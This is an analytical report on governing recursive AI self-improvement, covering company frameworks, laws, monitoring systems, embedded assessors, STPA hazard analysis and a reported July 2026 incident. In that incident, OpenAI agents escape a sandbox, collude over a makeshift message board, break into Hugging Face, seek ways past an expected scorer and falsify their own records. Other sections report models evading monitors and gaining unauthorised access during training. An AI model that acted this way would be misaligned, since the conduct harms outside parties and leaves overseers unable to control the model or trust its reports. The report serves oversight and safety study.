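In September 2026, OpenAI said the world should not pursue fully autonomous RSI "unless and until it can be done safely". In the meantime, it would build automated researchers that work under human supervision. The company also warned that people could lose practical control of AI development as AI does more of the research, according to Business Today. Earlier that year, Altman and Pachocki had already replaced the goal of fully autonomous research by 2028 with AI working "in tandem" with people, The Decoder reports.

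The company hopes automated research will help with alignment and also expects it to make AI cheaper. Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other dangerous AI, such as systems that break into critical infrastructure. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument is plausible for flaws in existing software. But the race to build defences would itself produce some of the dangerous models, so the argument cannot justify unlimited speed.

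The strength of a conditional position depends on its conditions, and OpenAI mostly decides for itself whether it has met them. Restricting one model can also shift work to others. After the company tightened security for Astra on 7 August, its computing power for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. OpenAI reports that a 17.2 per cent rise for other models offset about 85 per cent of that loss. The restriction may still have been sensible if the danger came from Astra, but it achieves little if the concern is the speed of research as a whole.

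By 30 November OpenAI had added another condition: limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, because people might come to follow its advice, even good advice, without being able to judge it. The company now says that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had said that stopping the development of general AI forever was neither possible nor desirable. The two statements are compatible, because the earlier one was about systems merely smarter than people, but OpenAI now accepts in principle that some technology may not be worth building.

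### Continuing under human direction

Dean Ball agrees that handing AI development over to AI would be a bad idea. He writes in Hyperdimensional that people should stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact", and that laws should enforce this worldwide. But he opposes a ban on using AI to help build better AI. He fears that the campaign against recursive self-improvement is following the same path as the climate movement, which in his view began by opposing carbon emissions and came to oppose growth.

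Ball mainly argues that weak recursion has benefits as well as dangers, and that a ban would lose those benefits. Skill in synthetic biology is dangerous, but medicine needs it, and hostile governments may already know about the software flaws that AI finds. Safety work would suffer too, because every leading company relies on AI to monitor agents, improve security and study alignment. Ball would instead require the largest companies to accept embedded evaluators, disclose serious incidents even when nobody was harmed, and undergo audits.

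These measures would be useful under any of the three positions. Ball's position is the easiest to adopt because it leaves current research in place, but it is also the most vulnerable to gradual change, since it depends on people noticing when their control has become nominal. Asking who sets the tasks is not enough to detect this. In the example of the skipped certificate check, people could have set every task and the engineer would still have approved a change that nobody understood.

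## What current safety assessments and laws examine

An assessor would have to look at how the laboratory reviews changes to notice that the engineer's approval meant nothing, because tests of the finished model would not show it. Critics complain that current safety work consists almost entirely of such tests. They want systems-level analysis, which covers models together with their scaffolds, evaluators, people and organisations. Their complaint was largely fair a year ago. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* defined third-party assessments as "evaluations conducted on frontier models". OpenAI has since let outsiders examine parts of its monitoring and training, but most of the tests and legal triggers that create obligations still concern models.

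### Thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability levels at which the company must have safeguards in place, and self-improvement is one of the categories it tracks. In the 2025 edition, a model reaches "High" in this category if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be an agent better than any human research scientist. Another would be OpenAI producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months.

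OpenAI does not release a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model rated Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical rating on 1 September 2026, for Astra's skill at cyberattacks.

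Whether a company meets a self-improvement threshold depends as much on the laboratory as on the model. Chips, staff and how managers use agents all affect the pace of research, so the same model could meet a threshold at one company and miss it at another. A company whose research doubled in pace would meet the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but not OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase.

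A company may be late to recognise that it has crossed a threshold based on pace. If a laboratory had to run at five times its old speed for three months before the speed-up counted as sustained, it would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in 15 months. In its amended share filing of 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it had failed to identify significant accelerations before they happened and might fail again, according to the Romanian report *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*. Eight days before it told investors to treat the threshold as met, Anthropic had stated that none of its current models had crossed it.

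In the same filing, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and develop future frontier models without substantial human oversight, even if this became technically possible. The statement is useful to have on record, but it is a forecast that Anthropic could revise without breaking a commitment.

### What a system card tests

A system card is the report in which a developer describes a model's capabilities and safeguards at release. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated none of that family's three models High for self-improvement. According to the passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates GPT-6.2 Astra High but not the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, making Astra the first model OpenAI has released with that rating. OpenAI used five tests.

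| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why an OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a faster program for a calculation on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set accuracy in less time |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at one task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power |
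| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a model from competition data and make predictions on unseen examples |

Each of the five tests scores one model on a bounded task. Mowshowitz thinks they are too few to give a clear picture, but adequate when combined with experience of using the model internally. That seems right for the rating, because High depends on how useful the model is to researchers, and OpenAI's researchers use it every day.

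The tests are a poor match for the dangers OpenAI describes in the same card. Its threat model for self-improvement begins with corrupted research, in which a model could alter evaluation code, produce unsuitable training data, put vulnerabilities into research software or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such work may look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but if it gets past automated checks and human reviewers, it could compromise the safety measures for later models. This systems-level risk resembles the inherited faults and overloaded reviewers described in earlier sections. None of the five tests measures how often a corrupted change would get past the checks, so a high score shows only that a model is capable enough for the danger to matter.

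Other parts of the card come closer to examining the whole system. OpenAI reports that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they described their work. Reviewers with little time depend on such descriptions, so this finding is also evidence about how well human review will work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has a section on unintended communication between agents, which no test of a single agent could reveal. A few days after publishing it, OpenAI added the caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

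### What the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. It calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life and lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of risk.

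For recursive self-improvement, the most important gap in the EU AI Act is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A laboratory could build several successors with a model it never releases. The Act would cover the successors once they reached the European market, but it might not cover the original model.

A trigger based on training also misses improvements that need no training. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, improved without any further training of its underlying model.

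American state laws go further in one respect, because they cover risks from a company's internal use of its own models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. These developers also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the Californian law but shortens the deadline for reporting most serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. Both laws rely on frameworks that the companies write themselves, so how closely anyone examines an improvement loop depends mainly on the company that runs it.

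Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the European code and the Californian law. OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if it could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This definition suits a cyberattack better than a safeguard that weakens a little with each generation of models, because the harm from a weakened safeguard may come long after the update that made it possible. The framework also defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down "a model". A laboratory might still be able to switch off every model it runs but have lost control of the process that builds them, because it no longer knows which of its tests, datasets and research results it can trust.

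The table compares the instruments.

| Instrument | What it assesses | When | Who assesses | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Whether a model greatly speeds up or automates AI research | Before release, and during development for Critical | OpenAI's staff and leaders | Safeguards before release (High) or already during development (Critical) |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress | When staff expect or observe it | Anthropic; METR has reviewed one risk report | Anthropic manages the risk under its own policy |
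| GPT-6.2 system card | Capabilities, conduct and safeguards of two models | At release | OpenAI, with some outside tests | A public record of the reasons for release |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Systemic risks of models above a training threshold | During the model's life, with a report by release | The developer; the European Commission can investigate | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
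| California's law | The developer's framework, including internal use | Continuously, with regular summaries | The developer | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's law | Much the same as California's | From January 2027 | The developer, under a new state office | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

In every row, the developer does most or all of the assessment. This is partly unavoidable, because only the developer can see the whole process, but it makes arrangements for giving outsiders access more important.

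### Watching training and internal use

Since its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI has extended its safeguards to earlier stages of development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers research, internal use and public release in turn. The company required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment test before staff could use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also began to monitor everything the model does on a task, including its written reasoning.

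OpenAI describes an earlier incident in which a model worked around a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable on their own. The approval system checked one action at a time and let them through. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards to assess the outcome a sequence of actions is working towards.

OpenAI's new monitoring has three layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Simple detectors look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and its use of tools. Finally, investigating agents can read the full record and decide whether a person needs to step in. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of Codex.

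OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with these safeguards in place. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the original break-in. This is encouraging, but the designers already knew what had happened, so a live case from September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured server, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Even so, a record of flagged incidents would leave out any that the monitoring missed entirely.

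Whether monitoring works depends on the model as well as the monitor. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at this in some tests.

This makes one of OpenAI's more reassuring results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The number of flags is the number of violations multiplied by the share that the monitor detects. For example, an old model might misbehave 100 times with the monitor catching 90 per cent, and a new one 75 times with the monitor catching 60 per cent. Flags would then fall by half, from 90 to 45, but missed violations would triple,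 from 10 to 30. OpenAI saw most of the evasion only when it told the model to evade, so the real fall in detection is probably smaller than in this example. Still, nobody can infer how often a model misbehaves from its flag count without knowing how well the monitor works on that model.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test the monitoring system as well. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to bypass restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. Testing a model by itself would not have revealed either flaw. OpenAI reports that it has fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the two groups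 had not verified this. The company received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose that it had done so.

### Assessors inside the company

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work, which covers much more than finished models. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training. METR looks at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce searches for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this.

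Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims that they will examine.

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate provocation, do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, the safeguards would detect it.

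OpenAI presents these assessments as a complement to its safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Listing the claims separately shows that the third depends on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use means little if the monitors would have missed an attempt. The first claim is about training itself, which ordinary capability tests don't examine.

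OpenAI wants safety arguments of this kind to come before further training as well as before release. According to InfoCom, OpenAI proposed a set of capability thresholds on 30 November, and the criteria for the first would focus on whether people can monitor the models. OpenAI chose this focus because it finds that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The focus is a good one, because every later claim about a model's behaviour depends on people being able to monitor it.

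Assessors have more access to OpenAI's models than to the company itself. They can see model checkpoints, source code and training data. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

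Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but points out that Altman had promised access like an employee's. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The company has a legitimate interest in stopping rumours from becoming findings, but staff are often the only people who can tell assessors that reviewers have stopped reading changes or that a manager overruled a warning. Restricting conversations with staff leaves assessors least informed about the human part of the system, which tests of models already miss.

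### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that laws on frontier AI should apply to companies. The rules would cover a company based on its own characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research. Regulators would then examine how the company manages risk across all its activities, much as bank regulators supervise a bank without approving each loan.

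One of their reasons is that training compute has become a worse guide to a model's capability, since a model can gain a lot by reasoning for longer after training. Another is that some of the danger arises without a model being released, such as when a company uses a model internally or fails to protect its research methods. A company-based rule can also avoid the constant revision that a definition of a dangerous model needs as the technology changes.

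A single duty to manage the risks of automated research would suit recursive self-improvement well, because it would cover unreleased research models, scaffold changes that involve no training, and review teams that are too small. It would also work for a laboratory that finishes a model every few weeks, since an inspector could study the process that all the models share.

The main objection to regulating companies rather than individual models is that a dangerous developer may be small. Someone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open model could start an improvement loop without spending enough to attract a regulator. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by combining the two approaches. California partly does this already, because its strictest duties apply only to companies that have trained a large enough model and earn more than $500 million a year. Another risk is that regulators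 end up checking a company's paperwork instead of what it does. A bank inspector can compare the accounts with actual payments, and an AI inspector would need something similar, such as records of which changes people reviewed and what they rejected.

Some of this is beginning to happen without a new law. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth before safety. The allegations concern the company's conduct, and no court has tested them yet. OpenAI has also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between leading AI companies and the government. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki thinks the companies' own frameworks may have to become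 mandatory standards, with a role for outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

OpenAI also wants a legal requirement for AI companies to publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's own figures are an example of what companies might disclose. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents consumed more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Unlike model tests, these figures describe the development process. They indicate how much work the agents do, but not how much of it anyone checked, which a regulator would also want to know.

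### What researchers measure

Academic research has a similar gap. Pu and colleagues audited the evidence in published work on self-improving systems and sorted it into three levels: a single update, the effects that successors inherit, and changes to the improvement mechanism itself. They found that studies at the third level, where recursion happens, examine capability gains more directly than they examine whether safety constraints survive and whether people can still intervene.

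The audit depends on which papers Pu and colleagues chose and how they coded them, and it cannot cover tests that laboratories keep private. But its findings are consistent with the experiments described earlier. Hyperagents reports how much its system improved, while the evidence that the system can pass on a security flaw came from Roesner and Kohno, who were looking for one. Pu and colleagues also cite a survey that found limited evidence of systems being repaired and then allowed to keep adapting.

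Combining separate studies of individual properties does not show how often those properties occur together. Suppose a self-improvement loop produces 100 versions of a system, of which 80 are more capable, 80 keep their safety constraints and 80 allow people to undo the latest change. The number of versions with all three properties could be anywhere from 40 to 80. Finding that number requires measuring all three in the same versions.

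Pu and colleagues propose testing a change to the improvement mechanism with a comparison they call paired continuations. In this report's terms, the mechanism is the updater together with the rules for accepting its changes.

1. Take one version of the system and make two identical copies, with the same model, memory, tools and skills.
2. Let one copy continue with the old mechanism and the other with the revised one.
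3. Give both the same budget for the continuation, for example 100 hours on the same chips.
4. Score the results with one outside evaluator that neither copy can change.
5. Repeat this from several starting versions and average the differences.
6. Record separately what it cost to find the revised mechanism.

If $Y(S_i, U)$ is the score that starting version $S_i$ reaches with mechanism $U$, the effect of replacing $U$ with $U'$ over $n$ pairs is

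$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,Y(S_i, U') - Y(S_i, U)\,\right]$$

Suppose a system scores 50 at the start and would reach 56 with the old mechanism or 60 with the revised one. Simply comparing the scores before and after would attribute all 10 points to the revision, but the old mechanism would have produced 6 of them anyway, so the revision's effect is 4.

Pairing also reduces the number of runs needed. If starting versions differ in quality with a standard deviation of 8 points, and chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 3 points to each continuation, the difference between two unrelated runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(8^2+3^2)} \approx 12$ points. When both runs share a starting point, the variation in starting quality cancels, which leaves $\sqrt{2 \times 3^2} \approx 4$ points. The same precision then requires about an eighth as many runs, provided that a good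 start helps both mechanisms equally.

Recording the search time separately prevents the different mistake of ignoring the hours spent finding a revision. If the search for the revised mechanism took 300 hours, the system spent 400 hours in total to reach 60. The old mechanism might have reached 61 in the same 400 hours. The revision would then be a real improvement that had not yet saved as many hours as the search took, though it might do so if later runs reused it. For anyone worried about an accelerating loop, this matters more than the 4 points, because a mechanism cannot speed up the loop if finding it takes more hours than it saves.

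The same pairs can provide the missing safety evidence. Researchers could count how often each final version accepts harmful requests or skips a security check, and order both copies to stop halfway and return to an earlier version. If the copy using the revised mechanism gained 4 points but made several more updates after the order to stop, researchers who looked only at capability scores would have favoured the revised mechanism.

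## How to analyse the whole development system

Paired continuations can show whether a new way of making improvements is safe in an experiment. Its safety in a laboratory also depends on what the agents can access, who receives an alert at night and whether that person may stop a training run. Systems-level analysis covers all of this. Its central claim is that some hazards arise from interactions between parts, so testing each part separately cannot find them.

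Model tests are still important. A model that lies about its results is dangerous almost anywhere, and testing the model is the best way to find out whether it lies. The argument for analysing the whole system is only that a laboratory could test everything it uses and still be unsafe.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

The idea comes from engineering. Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in systems controlled by software, set it out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the craft unfolded its legs during the descent, the jolt probably set off a sensor meant to detect the ground. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. The legs, the sensor and the software all worked as their designers intended, but nobody had made sure the software would ignore the jolt.

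Roel Dobbe applied this tradition to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that safety depends on how a model, its users and the institutions around it work together, so technical fixes to the model are not enough. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). If someone asks a model for a polite email inviting staff to open an attachment, the model cannot tell from the request whether the attachment is a newsletter or malware, but a filter that scans attachments can. Their argument is weaker for a model with a hidden objective, because that problem is in the model itself.

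Large numbers of agents add further interactions to analyse. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues describe three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents that share a goal may not coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may cooperate when people don't want them to, which they call collusion. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues consider the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialised agents, in which case no test of a single model would reveal it.

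The number of agents matters even if they are all identical, because one agent's rare behaviour can determine the outcome. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to contact the others. A laboratory that tests 100 agents one at a time has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing only typical behaviour ($0.999^{100}$). If it then runs 20,000 agents in parallel, it should expect about 20 of them to find a way, and one is enough if it can tell the rest.

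### Leveson's hazard analysis

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. Analysts identify who has to keep the system within safe limits and how they might fail to. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), which she wrote with John Thomas, divides the work into four steps. These can be illustrated with a laboratory whose research agents write data and code for a successor.

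The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. Here these could be harm to people outside the laboratory, and loss of control over the models or the process that builds them. They then name the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. Three would be enough to start with:

- An agent can act outside the environment that the laboratory assigned to it.
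- A successor trains on material that nobody except its author has checked.
- Agents behave dangerously without the knowledge of anyone who could stop them.

In the second step, the analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, each with the actions it can take and the feedback it receives about what is happening.

| Controller | What it controls | Actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research managers | Which runs go ahead | Approve, pause or cancel a run | Scores, progress reports |
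| On-call staff | Runs in progress | Stop a run, cut off its access | Alerts, logs |
| Training system | The successor's parameters | Reward or penalise behaviour | The scorer's result |
| Research agents | The successor's data and code | Write, edit or submit work | Test results, files, messages |

Each controller relies on a process model, Leveson's term for the controller's picture of what it controls. Staff who assume a sandbox is secure will interpret an alert from inside it differently from staff who suspect it leaks.

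The third step is to identify how each action could be unsafe. STPA has four categories of unsafe control action. The table applies them to stopping a run and to admitting an agent's work to the successor's training data. The laboratory might give the decision about training data to a reviewer.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Stopping a run | Admitting an agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts when action is needed | Staff leave a run going after its agents have left the sandbox | The reviewer leaves out examples that would correct a known fault |
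| Someone acts when it is unsafe | Staff stop the run in a way that erases its logs | The reviewer admits records of tasks that the agent solved by cheating |
| Someone acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff stop the run after the agents have reached another company | The reviewer admits the records before an investigation has finished |
| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | Staff lift the stop before they know what the agents did | The reviewer goes on admitting work from an agent that staff have withdrawn |

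The last step is to look for causes. A dangerous run might continue because the alert shows staff strange network traffic but not what the agents are writing to each other. Staff might trust the sandbox and take the traffic for an odd test result, or think that only a research manager may cancel an expensive run. They might also order a stop that part of the system fails to carry out. Each cause suggests a different remedy, and only the last cause is a technical fault in the ordinary sense.

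The ten actions in the first table give 40 such questions, which a small team could work through in a few weeks. Testing every combination of 30 yes-or-no conditions would take more than a billion tests.

A self-improving laboratory has to repeat the analysis because the diagram changes. If an agent takes over the review of training data, it becomes a controller of its own successor, and somebody has to ask what information it receives and when it might approve the wrong thing. Gong and colleagues list useful places to look for such changes: what agents store, the model's parameters, the evaluation and its environment, the computing systems that enforce permissions, and the procedures for making updates. They also separate the size of a risk from the effectiveness of its controls. A laboratory needs to assess both, because a control that nobody has seriously tried to bypass may look more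 effective than it is.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards and relied on a sandbox to contain the agents. It ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, and they had no intended way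 to contact each other or the internet.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. The research model powered roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

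OpenAI's report shows that the trouble began much earlier.

| Date | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for each other during training and reached the internet | One team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to a shared internal service | Followed an alert to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
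| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new board, reached the internet and found exposed login details | Did not detect the escape |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 16–20 July | Gained access to more of OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert on 19 July and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

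In STPA's terms, staff did not stop the run on 27 June when they should have, and lifted a stop too soon on 7 July. On 27 June, staff had received an alert and traced it to the right evaluation, so better detection would not have been enough. They lacked an accurate picture of the danger. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of agents communicating with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that early signals could have led to an earlier response.

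The evaluations also ran on systems that OpenAI did not monitor by default, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several evaluations at once. The same shortage of human attention limits code review, but missing something in these evaluations had much worse results.

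### What the research model had learned in training

Rebuilding the service erased the agents' first message board but left the research model unchanged. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the board and the route to the internet were open. When evaluations resumed, its agents found a new way to leave messages within about a day.

OpenAI reviewed records of the model's training and found that the training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools could not set the time. The agent looked for and found access it was not supposed to have, used it to change the time and received the reward. Over one of the training runs that produced the model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing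 data with other agents, rose sharply.

This is the same pattern of variation, selection and inheritance as in the permission example, but at the scale of a leading laboratory. The evidence comes from OpenAI's own analysis, and METR did not examine the training. But the analysis fits the order of events, and OpenAI had little reason to invent a finding that makes its training look worse.

For recursive self-improvement, the most important question is whether the research model passed any of this on. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the model had influenced released models indirectly, for example by generating training data for them. OpenAI reports that on 25 July it stopped training and running models derived from the research model. It now plans to run alignment tests on internal models that teach other models, and to filter the data they produce more strictly.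 These measures are sensible, but Nief and colleagues' work on hidden traits suggests that filtering may not be enough.

Faults also spread through the agents' surroundings. On 19 July, a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, without needing to inherit anything through its parameters.

### The scorer that the agents tried to fool

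In OpenAI's tests, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 are probably impossible. They make up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would check their records to see how they had obtained each flag. Although OpenAI was not running such a check, the agents spent days looking for ways to get past one. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the check they expected worked.

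OpenAI's report places more emphasis on the agents' search for ready-made solutions. METR's account seems better supported, because it draws on the agents' written reasoning, and many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. On either account, the agents acted on a false process model, as the on-call staff did.

The imagined check also led some agents to tamper with their records. At least 20 per cent of the agents whose records METR read showed an interest in altering those records, and about 7 per cent managed to falsify small parts as an experiment. A laboratory that announces stricter checks on cheating may therefore get more tampering unless it also protects its records. It could reduce the motive to tamper by removing impossible tasks, or by giving agents credit for correctly reporting that a task cannot be done.

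### What the group could do that one agent could not

Some experiments would have left the agent that tried them unable to complete its own task. Suppose such an experiment has a 1 per cent chance of finding a trick that works for 700 agents. An agent that counts only its own score should refuse to run it, but the group would lose one task and gain seven on average.

METR found that agents volunteered for such experiments. One coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments and appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressured them to take part. Agents also set up ways to learn what happened after one of them submitted its answer and stopped running. A test of a single agent could not have shown any of this.

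When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their task but favoured helping the others. OpenAI thinks this came partly from training with an official collaboration tool, which taught the model that cooperating with other agents is beneficial.

The group never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied, its members sometimes got into conflicts, and METR could not tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted them. But there is now a real example of both the collusion Hammond describes and the pooling of abilities Tomašev describes.

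### Who acts on an alert

In OpenAI's replay of the incident, its extended monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that no one outside the company has published a check of this result, and that OpenAI's monitors for this kind of misbehaviour were not active during the July evaluations. The replay therefore compares the new system with almost no monitoring, so some improvement is unsurprising.

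An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. According to Diario TI, false alarms keep OpenAI from sending alerts around the clock for everything it monitors. Staff are notified at any hour only about alerts from frontier training. Other alerts wait until working hours, and notifications are off for internal use of Codex. If working hours run from nine to five on weekdays, an alert late on Friday could wait 64 hours, more than twice the warning that the replay gave. Attacks can begin on a weekend, as the one on Hugging Face did on a Saturday.

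OpenAI now expects staff who receive an alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also working on a system that would pause the activity if nobody responded. The 30-minute rule is probably the most valuable change for a case like that of 27 June, when staff saw the alert and let the run continue.

### What each kind of analysis would have shown

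The table compares what a laboratory could have learned before 8 July by testing the research model and by analysing the whole system.

| Question | Tests of the model | Systems-level analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model find and exploit security flaws? | Yes, and ExploitGym was there to measure this | Relies on the model test |
| Does it cheat on impossible tasks? | Yes, if someone includes such tasks and reads the records | Asks why the benchmark contains them and what the scorer rewards |
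| Will separate agents start to cooperate? | Not visible with one agent at a time | Identifies every service that the agents share |
| Would staff stop a dangerous run? | Not tested | Asks what staff can see and what they may decide |
| Does erasing the message board solve the problem? | Only a new test of the model would show this | Traces which models trained while the board existed |

OpenAI had a good reason for each of its choices. Persistent models can do harder work, collaboration saves time, agents need software packages, and a test with the safeguards on would understate what a model can do. The danger came from making all these choices together, with impossible tasks and without monitoring.

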